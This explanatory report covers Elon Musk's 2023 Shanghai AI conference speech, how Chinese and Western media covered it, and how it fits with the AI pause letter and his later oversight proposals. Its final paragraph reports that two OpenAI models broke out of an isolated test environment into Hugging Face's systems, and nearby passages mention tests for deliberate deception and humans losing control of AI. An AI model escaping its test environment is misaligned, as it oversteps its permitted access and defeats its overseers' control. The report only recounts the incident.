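# Elon Musk's video address to the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

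## The conference and what Musk said there

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly exhibition and policy meeting in Shanghai. Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave an eight-minute video address at the opening ceremony of the sixth conference on 6 July 2023. He said that robots might come to outnumber people and that Tesla would probably achieve full self-driving within the year. He also called for regulatory oversight of very powerful AI and predicted that China would be strong in AI.

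### The setting

The Shanghai city government runs WAIC with seven national bodies, according to *马斯克:中国有很强人工智能 下决定一定能做好*, a news digest that 常喜 (2023) posted on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity. The seven are the state planning commission, the ministries of industry and of science, the national internet regulator, the academies of sciences and of engineering, and the national science association. Shanghai's Party secretary and mayor attended the opening, and the city counts AI as one of its three strategic industries, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023).

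Shanghai held the first WAIC in 2018. The 2023 edition was the first since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yicai Global (2023) reported that more than 400 companies filled 50,000 square meters and that exhibitors showed over 30 large models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT. It attributed the growth in corporate attendance and floor space mainly to the AI boom. Business deals are part of the conference's purpose. In *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai*, China Daily reporter He (2023) wrote that the five earlier editions had drawn over 600,000 in-person visitors and produced 200 major industrial projects worth 70 billion yuan.

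Relations between Washington and Beijing over AI were poor by then. In October 2022 the US government had greatly widened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Developers need many such chips to train large models. Tracy Qu and Ann Cao wrote in the *South China Morning Post* (*Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI*) that the controls had hobbled Chinese AI development, and that Washington was reportedly considering further limits on chips and on cloud computing. Those who followed Musk in the program included executives from two Chinese companies under US trade sanctions, the AI developer SenseTime and the telecoms group Huawei.

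American companies took part all the same. The head of Microsoft's China business spoke at the opening. The US chip designer Qualcomm and Huawei's cloud business were among the five winners of the conference's top prize, the SAIL Award, according to 环球网's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023).

Musk had appeared at the conference before. In 2019 he came to Shanghai to discuss the future of AI with Jack Ma of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, and in 2020 he sent a video message. In 2023 he was the highest-profile foreign speaker at the opening. The conference has since gained further status. China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote in July 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* described that year's conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of global AI development.

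### Sources for the wording

The audience in Shanghai saw the 2023 address as a video. The account below draws on press reports that quoted and paraphrased parts of it. Qu and Cao's article, which 常喜 reproduced in full below the Chinese digest, has the longest run of quotations in English. TMTPost's *Musk Says Tesla's Full Self-Driving Tech Available By Yearend* (2023) covers more of the talk, but mostly in paraphrase.

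The reports present the parts of Musk's talk in different orders. TMTPost, a Chinese business site, put the cars first because they were its headline. A summary on the Taiwanese technology site mashdigi, *Elon Musk once again called for greater regulation of artificial intelligence technology*, covers computing power, robots, cars and regulation, in that order. The account below follows mashdigi's order, which makes sense for a talk, and puts the remarks on China at the end, as TMTPost does.

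### Computing power, robots and abundance

Musk seems to have begun by comparing machine computing power with human brainpower. He said that computing power grows steeply every year while humanity's brainpower does not, so the gap between them widens. In the Chinese paraphrase that 环球网 published, he concluded that the present is the most critical period for human civilization. TMTPost reported the comparison as a prediction that human intelligence will make up a smaller and smaller percentage of all intelligence.

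If machines and humans had equal computing power, the human share would be half. If machine computing power then grew tenfold, the human share would fall to about 9 percent, and if it grew a hundredfold, to about 1 percent. The press accounts include no figures, units or dates from Musk. The argument also treats computing power as a measure of intelligence, which is a large assumption, since a data center full of processors may only be storing video. The ratio supports a claim that machines will matter more, but it cannot show whether or when they will outthink people.

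Musk then turned from computing power to robots. He said the number of robots "may, at some point, exceed one to one ratio" with humans, and that the eventual figure could be much greater. He had made a similar forecast four months earlier, at Tesla's Investor Day in March 2023, when he said that humanoid robots might pass one per person and added that it was "not even clear what an economy is at that point" (Fortune, 2023). He hedged the forecast both times and gave no date in either quotation.

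Musk had in mind Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, which made its first appearance in China on the WAIC exhibition floor. It stood 173 cm tall and weighed 73 kg. Musk hoped to sell a million a year at around $20,000 each, according to Li in *LLMs bring new hope and question to humanoid robots*. At that rate, it would take some 8,000 years to make one for each of the about eight billion people on Earth, even if none wore out. Musk's prediction therefore depends on production growing by several orders of magnitude, at Tesla or elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Tesla was aiming to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, with exponential growth to follow. Other companies had entered the field by the time of the speech. At the same opening ceremony, the Shanghai firm Fourier Intelligence presented GR-1, a humanoid that can walk at 5 km an hour and carry 50 kg.

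Musk said Optimus needed only enough intelligence for "boring, repetitive or dangerous tasks that humans would much prefer not to do," and he presented it as a supplement to human workers. He had high hopes for large numbers of such robots. According to TMTPost's paraphrase, he said that because robots are far more productive than people, they would bring humanity into a post-scarcity era in which everyone can have whatever they want. Wang (2023), in *Automatons, for the people, shine at conference*, gave the line as "whatever one desires will be instantly obtainable," which reads like his English translated into Chinese and back.

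In these reports, Musk does not explain who would own the robots or how their output would reach people without wages. In the same part of the talk, he called the change "very profound" and said people needed to be careful that it benefited humanity.

### Self-driving cars

Musk also made an economic case for self-driving. According to TMTPost, he said that people use a car for 10 to 20 hours a week, and that full automation could raise this to 168 hours, which is every hour of the week. On these figures, automation could multiply use by at most about 8 for a car now driven 20 hours a week, and about 17 for one driven 10 hours.

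No real car could reach that ceiling, because cars need charging, cleaning and repairs. Few people want a ride at four in the morning, and a robotaxi drives part of its distance empty between passengers. A car in use 60 hours a week would still bring a gain of three to six times, enough to change the economics of owning one. Musk also said that Tesla was very interested in licensing the technology to other carmakers.

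Musk then said Tesla was "very close to achieving full self-driving without human supervision," according to an AFP report carried by The Jakarta Post, *Musk predicts Tesla self-driving cars 'later this year'* (2023). He predicted, calling it "only speculation," that Tesla would reach "maybe what you would call four or five, I think later this year." These are the top two levels of the scale engineers use to grade driving automation, which starts at 0, fully manual. A level 4 car needs no human under set conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city in tolerable weather, while a level 5 car needs no human under any conditions. According to the Chinese digest, Musk supported his prediction by saying that Tesla was already testing on American roads and that the cars now rarely needed a human to step in.

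Musk admitted that he had made such forecasts before and been wrong, but said "I feel like we're closer to it than we ever have been." Goh and Sun (2020) reported one of those earlier forecasts, from his video message to the same conference in July 2020. He had said then that Tesla was "very close" to level 5, and that he was confident of having "the basic functionality for Level 5 autonomy complete this year." The 2023 forecast was looser, since it allowed for level 4 and included the word "speculation." The evidence for it was thin. By March 2023 drivers had covered nearly 200 million miles with the test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, but with a person at the wheel ready to take over. That mileage shows that the software is widely used, but not how the car would perform with nobody at the wheel.

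The forecast did not come true by the end of 2023, and Full Self-Driving still required constant driver supervision in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 Musk promised unsupervised driving in Austin, Texas, by that June, but the taxi service Tesla started in June was supervised and had 10 to 12 cars. In January 2026 he announced the removal of the safety monitors, the Tesla employees who rode along. Seven months later there were signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) and Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

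Since then the service has grown quickly. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. The company then had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). By late November the taxis served eight cities in Texas and Florida. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* explained that they also ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with supervising drivers because of California's rules. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, and Tesla did not make clear whether the mileage total included supervised miles.

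Waymo, a sister company of Google, still leads the American driverless taxi market. Tesla drove 558,000 miles with no monitor aboard in its best week up to mid-October 2026, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, about seven times as many (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

Tesla has reached level 4, more than two years later than Musk forecast. It has not reached level 5, because its taxis operate only within bounded service areas. People who own a Tesla do not yet have unsupervised driving either, and the company still sells them "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." Tesla has said that private customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but they would not yet be able to use them, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*.

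### Deep intelligence and the call for oversight

Musk distinguished limited AI, such as self-driving software, from "very deep intelligence," a phrase he used alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as "a computer intelligence that is smarter than all humans at everything." Many researchers set a lower bar, using AGI for a system that matches people across most tasks. They would call what Musk described superintelligence, the word TMTPost used in its summary. According to TMTPost, Musk tied the difference to scale, saying full AI would come from hundreds of thousands of high-performance computers, perhaps millions. Under this distinction, Tesla's cars count as limited AI, and so does Optimus, based on his description of it.

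Musk's warning was mild. He said people should be "very careful" in developing AGI and that it was "something we should be concerned about." He said the future with AI could be very positive, but there was "some chance of a negative future," and people should "do everything possible to ensure that the negative future does not come to pass." China Daily quoted this last remark, the strongest from the speech in these reports. The quotations don't describe or quantify the danger.

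Musk had spoken more sharply in February 2023, when he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that AI was "one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization," according to the English text reprinted in Redian News' *震惊!马斯克2023年世界政府峰会专访*. In the quotations from Shanghai, he does not call AI a risk to civilization or a threat to human survival. The word "civilization" appears in the Chinese coverage in the passage on computing power, where Musk was describing how much the present moment matters. The quotations cover only part of the eight-minute talk, so he may have put it more strongly elsewhere.

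Qu and Cao quoted his remedy: "it's important to have some sort of regulatory oversight." In the passages that press reports quoted, Musk did not name a national or international body to do the overseeing. He gave no rules there, such as a license before training a large model, a safety test before release or a duty to report accidents, and he set no threshold of computing power or ability above which oversight would begin. The passages also don't specify which countries he meant. This mattered in Shanghai because China's internet regulator was one of the hosts and several of the country's main AI developers were taking part. A listener could have taken the sentence as support for Chinese regulation, American regulation or a treaty between the two. The quotations don't mention a pause in AI training, which Musk had asked for in an open letter that March.

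### The prediction about China

Musk said China had a great many smart and talented people and that he had long admired "the sheer amount of talent and drive that exists in China." He continued, "China is going to be great at anything it puts its mind to," and said this included many sectors of the economy as well as artificial intelligence. The quotations here follow China Daily, and Qu and Cao's version differs by one word. TechNode (2023) published another English version, in which Musk admires the Chinese people's "wisdom and determination."

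This forecast is hard to test. In the quoted remarks, Musk gave no date or measure of greatness and did not specify whether he expected China to catch up with the United States or pass it. His main reason was talent, which is a fair basis for expecting good research. But in July 2023 the scarce resource for Chinese developers was advanced chips, and Qu and Cao noted that Musk did not mention the US export restrictions. Senior officials had received Musk in China only weeks earlier, in May.

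## How Chinese and Western media reported the speech

The largest group of Chinese reports mentioned neither Musk's praise of China nor his warning about AI. Others carried both, a few carried only the praise, and one carried only the warning. Two American outlets also ran the praise without the warning.

### Chinese coverage

Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, devoted an article to Musk on 7 July. *马斯克：相信未来中国将拥有非常强大的人工智能能力* (周渊, 2023) takes its headline from his prediction that China will have very strong AI, and opens with self-driving cars. His warning about AI comes late in the article but includes a reason for concern that the English quotations lack. Musk describes tens of thousands, hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced computers running deep AI. He calls this a "superintelligence" that is more capable than people and carries risks, and says it needs regulation to keep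 it working in an orderly way. He also says that AGI is not Tesla's current specialty.

On the day of the speech, He Qi reported in China Daily, the main English-language state newspaper, that Musk saw risks to society and thought regulation would be key to AI's future. The article then covered his praise of China at length. Two weeks later, in the same paper, Wang opened with Musk's promise of abundance and his forecast about robots. The rest of that article describes robots on show, including a crawler that inspects turbine blades from the inside and a machine that teaches children Chinese chess. The article doesn't mention Musk's warning or his praise of China.

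He Qi's article shares whole sentences with two others in English. 李's *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (2023) was written for the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, and She Xiaochen's *WAIC 2023: AI, LLMs, and more hopes for the future* (2023) for the news site Jiemian. All three report that Musk predicted full self-driving within the year and a "profound role" for AI in humanity's future. He Qi also includes the warning and the praise, while She Xiaochen quotes the warning but omits the praise.

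李's article, published a day after He Qi's, includes the praise but not the warning. In He Qi's text the warning comes between two sentences that also appear in 李's article, so it looks like the warning was cut. But the newspaper was evidently willing to print a discussion of AI's dangers, because the Chinese half of 李's article covers Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who spoke at the conference about guardrails to stop AI from deceiving or dominating people. LeCun also argued that strict regulation would not guarantee safety.

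Several Chinese reports left out both the warning and the praise:

- The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality ran a Shanghai Daily text that quotes only the forecast about robots.
- In China Securities Journal, a financial daily, 王 (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, gave Musk a few sentences on robots and cars.
- 环球网, the website of the newspaper Global Times, reported the gap in computing power and the critical period for civilization, but no call for regulation.
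- China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023), from a Shanghai site for international talent, has one neutral sentence about him. It goes through the same speakers and prizes as 环球网's report in almost the same order, so both may have drawn on a single handout.

Lack of space explains much of this, but not all of it. Most of these articles cover a whole trade fair at which Musk was one of many speakers, and reporters who gave him a sentence or two usually chose his remarks on robots or cars. But the Chinese digest that 常喜 posted, which draws on the mainland news services The Paper and Cailianshe, leaves out the warning even though it is mostly about Musk and has the praise in its headline. Either the compiler or the news services may have cut it. Beijing had little obvious reason to hide a call for regulation, since its own internet regulator was one of the conference's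 hosts.

Chinese reporters more consistently left out doubts about Tesla. He Qi, She Xiaochen, 李 and 周渊 reported Musk's new self-driving forecast without his admission that earlier ones had been wrong. 王 wrote that Tesla's technology had already reached full self-driving with basically no need for human intervention, though Musk had said only that it was "very close." The digest kept the admission, as did *Elon Musk praises China's AI prowess, expects Tesla to achieve full self-driving* (2023) on TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology.

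### Coverage outside mainland China

The French news agency AFP covered the speech as a story about cars. Its report, which Space Media Network carried, mentioned Musk's missed deadlines and US regulators' probes of Tesla's driver-assistance technology alongside the forecast. The rest of the background covered the size of China's electric-car market, Tesla's plan for a second Shanghai factory, its price cuts and its lower first-quarter earnings. The report did not mention AI risk or China's prospects in AI.

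Qu and Cao's report in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, led with Musk's faith in Chinese AI and his silence on US chip restrictions. It mentioned his warning about AGI and his call for oversight further down. It also reported that American consumers were suing Tesla, accusing it of misleading them about what Full Self-Driving could do.

Two American outlets relayed a Bloomberg story. Business Insider's *Elon Musk praises China's AI developments at state-backed conference* (2023) quoted Musk's praise, then described the setting, including the sponsors under US sanctions and OpenAI's absence. It does not mention AI risk or oversight. Fox Business' *Musk predicts China's AI capabilities will be strong, reports say* (2023) used part of the same quotation and added that, according to Bloomberg, Musk had also called for more regulatory oversight. Business Insider seems to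 have omitted that part of Bloomberg's story.

The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk praises China's 'very strong' AI development at Shanghai conference* (2023) quoted the praise at greater length and presented it as part of Musk's effort to stay in China's good graces. It too omitted the warning. It mentioned the open letter Musk had signed in March but described it as a request to freeze all AI training, when the letter concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

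None of these reports includes a reaction to the speech. Business Insider and Fox Business quoted Vivek Ramaswamy, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, but he was criticizing Musk's visit to China in May.

| Report | Main point about Musk | Warning or call for oversight | Praise of China | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Qi, China Daily, 6 July | AI's role in civilization, self-driving | Both | Yes | The conference |
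| Wang, China Daily, 20 July | Abundance, robots | No | No | Robots on show |
| 周渊, Wenhui Daily | Praise of China | Both | Yes | None |
| She Xiaochen, Jiemian | AI's role, self-driving | Warning | No | Exhibits |
| 李, 21st Century Business Herald | Praise of China | No | Yes | Chinese AI industry |
| 环球网 | Computing power | No | No | Other speakers, prizes |
| Information Office of Shanghai Municipality | Robots | No | No | Chinese AI industry |
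| 王, China Securities Journal | Robots, self-driving | No | No | Exhibits, prizes |
| AFP | Self-driving | No | No | Tesla's business and record |
| Qu and Cao, *South China Morning Post* | Praise of China | Both | Yes | Export controls, May visit |
| Business Insider | Praise of China | No | Yes | Sanctioned sponsors, May visit |
| Fox Business | Praise of China | Oversight | Yes | March letter, export controls, May visit |
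| Washington Examiner | Praise of China | No | Yes | Tesla's sales in China, March letter |

These articles are a small sample and include no television bulletins, so the proportions mean little. But China Daily and Wenhui Daily both printed the warning, which rules out a general suppression of it.

Most headlines that named Musk focused on his praise, in both Shanghai and the United States. In Wenhui Daily the praise reads as an endorsement by a famous foreigner, while the American outlets treated it as evidence about Musk and set it beside his business interests or his trip in May. Business Insider and the Washington Examiner did not mention in their coverage that Musk had asked a Chinese audience for oversight of AI.

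### Two English versions of the praise

The American reports also quote Musk differently. The Washington Examiner reported that he called himself a "tremendous admirer of the sheer amount of talent and drive" in China. Business Insider, citing Bloomberg, quoted him as saying, "I admire the Chinese people's wisdom and determination."

The *Washington Examiner*'s version of the passage is almost certainly what Musk said. *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post* printed parts of the same passage with small differences, such as "puts its mind to" in one and "puts its mind into" in the other. The *Examiner*'s text also keeps a "you know" and a repeated word, which suggests someone transcribed it from the audio.

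Bloomberg's version looks like it was translated back into English from a Chinese translation of Musk's speech. The Chinese column below gives a literal translation. Its first row comes from 周渊, and the other two use wording that 李 and 常喜 share.

| Part of the remark | English transcript | Chinese reports | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he admires | "talent and drive that exists in China" | the Chinese people's talent and drive | "the Chinese people's wisdom and determination" |
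| Chance of success | "great at anything it puts its mind to" | once China decides to do a thing, it can certainly do it well | "decide to do well in one thing, they will" |
| AI | "but also artificial intelligence" | including AI | "including in AI" |

Bloomberg's wording follows the Chinese in all three rows. The transcript doesn't contain "Chinese people's," "including" or any mention of deciding. The Chinese wording seems to have spread from a single text, because 李's article and the digest both mistakenly have 下定决定, roughly "make up one's decision." 周渊 used the normal phrase, 下定决心, "make up one's mind."

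The match is weaker for "wisdom and determination," because 周渊's words, 才华和干劲, would ordinarily be translated as "talent and drive." Wenhui Daily also printed its article on 7 July, a day after Business Insider quoted Bloomberg, so the article cannot have been Bloomberg's source. The English phrase may come from another Chinese report or from an interpreter at the conference.

TechNode printed the same two sentences as Bloomberg and credited its own Chinese-language edition. Two translators working separately would be unlikely to produce identical English, so one outlet probably copied the other, or both copied a third. TechNode's credit therefore suggests a Chinese origin but does not independently confirm it.

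Musk is unlikely to have said both things at different moments, because the two versions make the same points in the same order and none of these reports has both. The sentence about deciding to do things well is very likely a back-translation, and "wisdom and determination" likely is too. The difference affects the tone more than the substance. Musk's own phrasing is casual and concerns the talent found in a country, while Bloomberg's sounds more like a formal tribute to a nation. The tone mattered because American readers were judging whether he had flattered his hosts.

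Other details changed between the English and the Chinese. Musk said the human share of all intelligence would shrink, as 周渊 correctly reported. In 李's Chinese text, the share of artificial intelligence shrinks instead, which reverses the point and contradicts the first half of the same sentence.

The figures for car use differ as well. TMTPost reported Musk as saying that cars could be used for all 168 hours of the week with automation. In 周渊's account, he gave figures of 10 to 12 hours a week now and 50 to 60 with full automation, about five times as much. This version is more plausible, and Musk may have mentioned 168 only as the number of hours in a week. If so, the objection that no car can run around the clock does not apply to his claim.

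### Silence on export controls

Qu and Cao wrote in the first sentence of their *South China Morning Post* report that Musk had not addressed US restrictions on chip exports. Fox Business credited the newspaper and repeated the point, but made it sound more like a failing by writing that he spoke for eight minutes "neglecting to mention" tensions between the US and China. AFP, Business Insider, the Washington Examiner and the Chinese reports did not mention the omission, although Li described new chips that several Chinese companies had unveiled at the fair.

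The observation that Musk did not mention the controls comes from one newspaper and an outlet that repeated it. It is probably correct, since the talk was short and no report says he mentioned them. Qu and Cao added that the Biden administration was also working on limits on US investment in Chinese AI, as Treasury official Paul Rosen had told a hearing in May.

Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he thought about the controls, because criticizing them would have put him at odds with Washington and defending them would have offended his hosts. Qu and Cao did report a related view. An official Chinese statement about his visit in May said he opposed "decoupling," the deliberate separation of the U.S. and Chinese economies. That wording came from the Chinese government, and the parts quoted in these reports did not mention chips.

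## Whether the speech was consistent with the pause letter

Nothing that reporters quoted from the Shanghai speech contradicts the open letter Musk signed in March 2023. But he asked for much less in Shanghai, and by then he had a new AI company, which he had incorporated before the letter came out.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023. According to Carrier Management (2023), the Musk Foundation was the institute's biggest contributor, so Musk had closer ties to it than most signatories did.

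The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors." The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

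The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the results. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The signatories also wanted lasting regulation:

- new public authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic
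- auditing and certification of AI systems
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not stop all AI research or affect products already on the market. It was also hard to apply, because the letter gives no measure of a system's power. The FAQs refer to "larger" models, but size is a different test, since a small model can outperform a large one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether another model was larger.

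### The letter and the speech compared

| Point | Pause letter | Speech, as the press quoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new systems | Stop | No request |
| Duration | At least six months | None |
| Threshold | More powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Governments | Moratorium if labs do not pause, then new authorities | "some sort of regulatory oversight" |
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilization | "some chance of a negative future" |
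| Hope | A "flourishing future" | Abundance produced by robots |

The two requests are compatible, since public oversight was one of the lasting measures in the letter. They are a little closer in 周渊's Wenhui Daily report, where Musk linked the need for regulation to very large amounts of computing power, which the signatories wanted tracked. His promotion of Tesla's self-driving software and Optimus robot does not conflict with the letter either, because neither was the kind of general-purpose system it was about.

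The timing is more awkward for Musk. A six-month pause beginning on 22 March would have lasted until 22 September, so he spoke when it should have been about half over. No leading lab had announced the kind of pause the letter described, and Google had said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. By the letter's terms, governments should have been stepping in to impose a moratorium. Musk's hosts were government bodies. As a guest with eight minutes to speak, he may have had good reasons not to ask them for a moratorium, but he did not do so in the quoted remarks, even though a pause was the letter's central demand.

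The speech also differed from the letter in tone. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." In Shanghai, Musk predicted that robots would outnumber people and presented this mostly as good news. But he had made much the same forecast at Tesla's Investor Day on 1 March, three weeks before the date on the letter, so his optimism about robots isn't evidence that he changed his mind between March and July.

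### Musk's record on regulation

The best argument that Musk was consistent is that he had been calling for regulation for years, in front of very different audiences. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilization and that governments should regulate it before a disaster happened. He gave a similar warning in Dubai in February 2023. In September 2023, two months after the Shanghai speech, he attended a closed forum with US senators and told reporters that AI needed a referee. He repeated the comparison in November at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where he said he wanted an independent body that could observe the leading developers and raise the alarm.

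Musk repeated his request for oversight in Washington and at Bletchley, which he would have had little reason to do if he had made it in Shanghai only to please officials there. He asked for a pause only once, by signing a letter that other people had organized. On this view, the speech was a short version of what he usually said.

Musk risked little by making such general requests. He took a riskier position in August 2024, when he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and guard against catastrophic harm. He described his support as a tough call. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor later vetoed it. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant what he said about oversight, because the bill's terms were specific and would probably have applied to his own company.

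### The founding of xAI

The case against Musk depends more on what he was doing than on what he said in Shanghai:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 11 April | Business Insider reports that he has bought about 10,000 graphics processors for an AI project at Twitter |
| 17 April | Fox News airs an interview in which he promises a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT" |
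| 6 July | Shanghai speech |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 4 November | xAI releases its chatbot, Grok, to a limited group |

Developers use graphics processors to train large models. The April report does not show whether Musk bought them before or after he signed the letter, but the company certainly existed before he signed. He also moved quickly from warnings to products. Fortune's *Elon Musk's AI startup is about to release its tech* (2023) reported that he announced the release of xAI's technology to a "select group" the day after the Bletchley summit ended.

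Musk did not break the terms of the letter. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model scored below GPT-4 in the company's own tests. A lab starting from nothing could have worked through all six months without coming near the limit.

Musk's signature looked suspicious because a pause that stops only the leader gives everyone else time to catch up, and he was a long way behind. Within days, Das (2023) accused him in *Halting AI* of sharing an ulterior motive with Chinese scientists who supported the letter. Another signatory with a commercial interest, Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI, urged people "to put commercial priorities to the side," Carrier Management reported. The signatories also included researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Canadian institute Mila, who had no such company to protect. A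 commercial interest makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes, but it does not make the argument for a pause wrong.

The conflict with the letter's purpose is clearer, because the signatories wanted labs to step back from a "dangerous race" that Musk was preparing to enter.

### The argument for a safer rival

Musk answered that he could not stop other developers, so he had better build something safer. On the day he announced xAI, he told two US congressmen that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that it did not seem realistic. He had explained to Fox News in April why his system might be safer. He said an AI built to understand the universe would probably not wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

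The first half of this answer is reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. A person can want a rule that binds everyone and keep competing until one exists, just as the owner of a power company can favor a carbon tax while still burning coal. This isn't hypocritical as long as the owner keeps pressing for the tax.

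The second half is much weaker. Another competitor reduces the danger only if it is safer and the extra safety outweighs the extra speed it brings to the race. Musk's earlier attempt to make AI safer by adding a competitor suggests that another would not reduce the danger. In *The Economist*'s interview with him, published in July 2026 and transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, which by his account was now the leader. He said these steps "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention."

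The order of events is also a problem for him. The argument explains why someone would start a lab after a pause had failed, but Musk incorporated his two weeks before the date on the letter, when he could not have known how other labs would respond. Perhaps he expected them to refuse and was preparing for it. If so, he signed a request he did not think would succeed, which is common with open letters but makes his signature count for less.

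Musk gave a different account of AI safety in April 2026, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he told the court AI would end up "killing us all" unless people who wanted to profit from it had no control over it. OpenAI's side countered that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it. xAI would also fail the standard Musk set in court, since it had become part of SpaceX, a company with shareholders.

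### China and the pause

Many opponents of a pause have argued that it would give China an advantage, and Musk told a Shanghai audience that China would be great at AI. His support for the letter and his speech can therefore make him appear to be holding back American labs while encouraging their Chinese competitors.

The letter does not support that reading. It doesn't mention China, and a pause by "all key actors" would have to include any Chinese lab that reached the threshold. In the summer of 2023, however, the Chinese labs, like xAI, were behind GPT-4, so they could have kept working while OpenAI waited.

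Musk's forecast that China would be strong in AI makes this problem harder to ignore, because a lasting restriction would then work only with Chinese participation. Shanghai was an obvious place to ask for it, but the press accounts do not show him doing so. Still, predicting that a country will succeed is not the same as helping it, and he has kept to the prediction since. He told The Economist, in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, that there was a "good chance" Chinese firms would lead at some point, this time citing China's electricity supply and its capacity to make robots. He also expected China to overcome its shortage of advanced chips by building its own chip-making machines.

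### From a pause to cross-testing

Musk's later statements show him giving up on a pause while keeping a weaker kind of oversight. At first his fear of AI seemed to turn into curiosity. In July 2025 he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would still want to be there to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator thezvi wrote that the long interview gave the impression that Musk was not very concerned about human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's summary, but Musk's July 2025 remark partly supports it.

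Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. He saw no way to stop it. He said that if a stop button existed, perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it," because he thought the most likely result was abundance for everyone. The interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. *The Economist* noted that this choice suited his business interests.

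He was making two claims here. The first, that nobody can stop AI, was already his position in July 2023. The second, that perhaps nobody should, was a change, since in 2023 he had said he would press pause if he could. A six-month pause is milder than a stop button, and he hedged the second claim, but it is still hard to reconcile with the letter, which said that society had paused other dangerous technologies and could do so again.

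In the same interview he proposed that leading labs give one another a week or two of early access to new models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he wanted this to begin immediately, with the government acting only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a competitor had flagged. After years of asking for a public regulator, he now wanted the labs to do most of the oversight themselves. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release.

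Musk made the proposal again on 14 September 2026 at the All-In Summit, a technology and business conference in Los Angeles. He said that instead of "grading your own homework," companies would have competitors grade it. He included "three or four" leading Chinese developers, and in July he had wanted reviewers to report dangers to both Washington and Beijing. Tests could check whether an AI system helps with biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceives, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). The proposal is more specific than anything the press quoted from him in Shanghai, and it covers which countries should take part, which he had left open there.

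Musk's proposal is still far from what the signatories wanted in 2023. They asked for independent auditors and new public authorities, and wrote that decisions about powerful AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders." They also wanted to stop the training of dangerous systems, while Musk's tests would come shortly before release, which could be too late. The day after he recorded the July interview, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation, two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A check just before release might not cover that stage.

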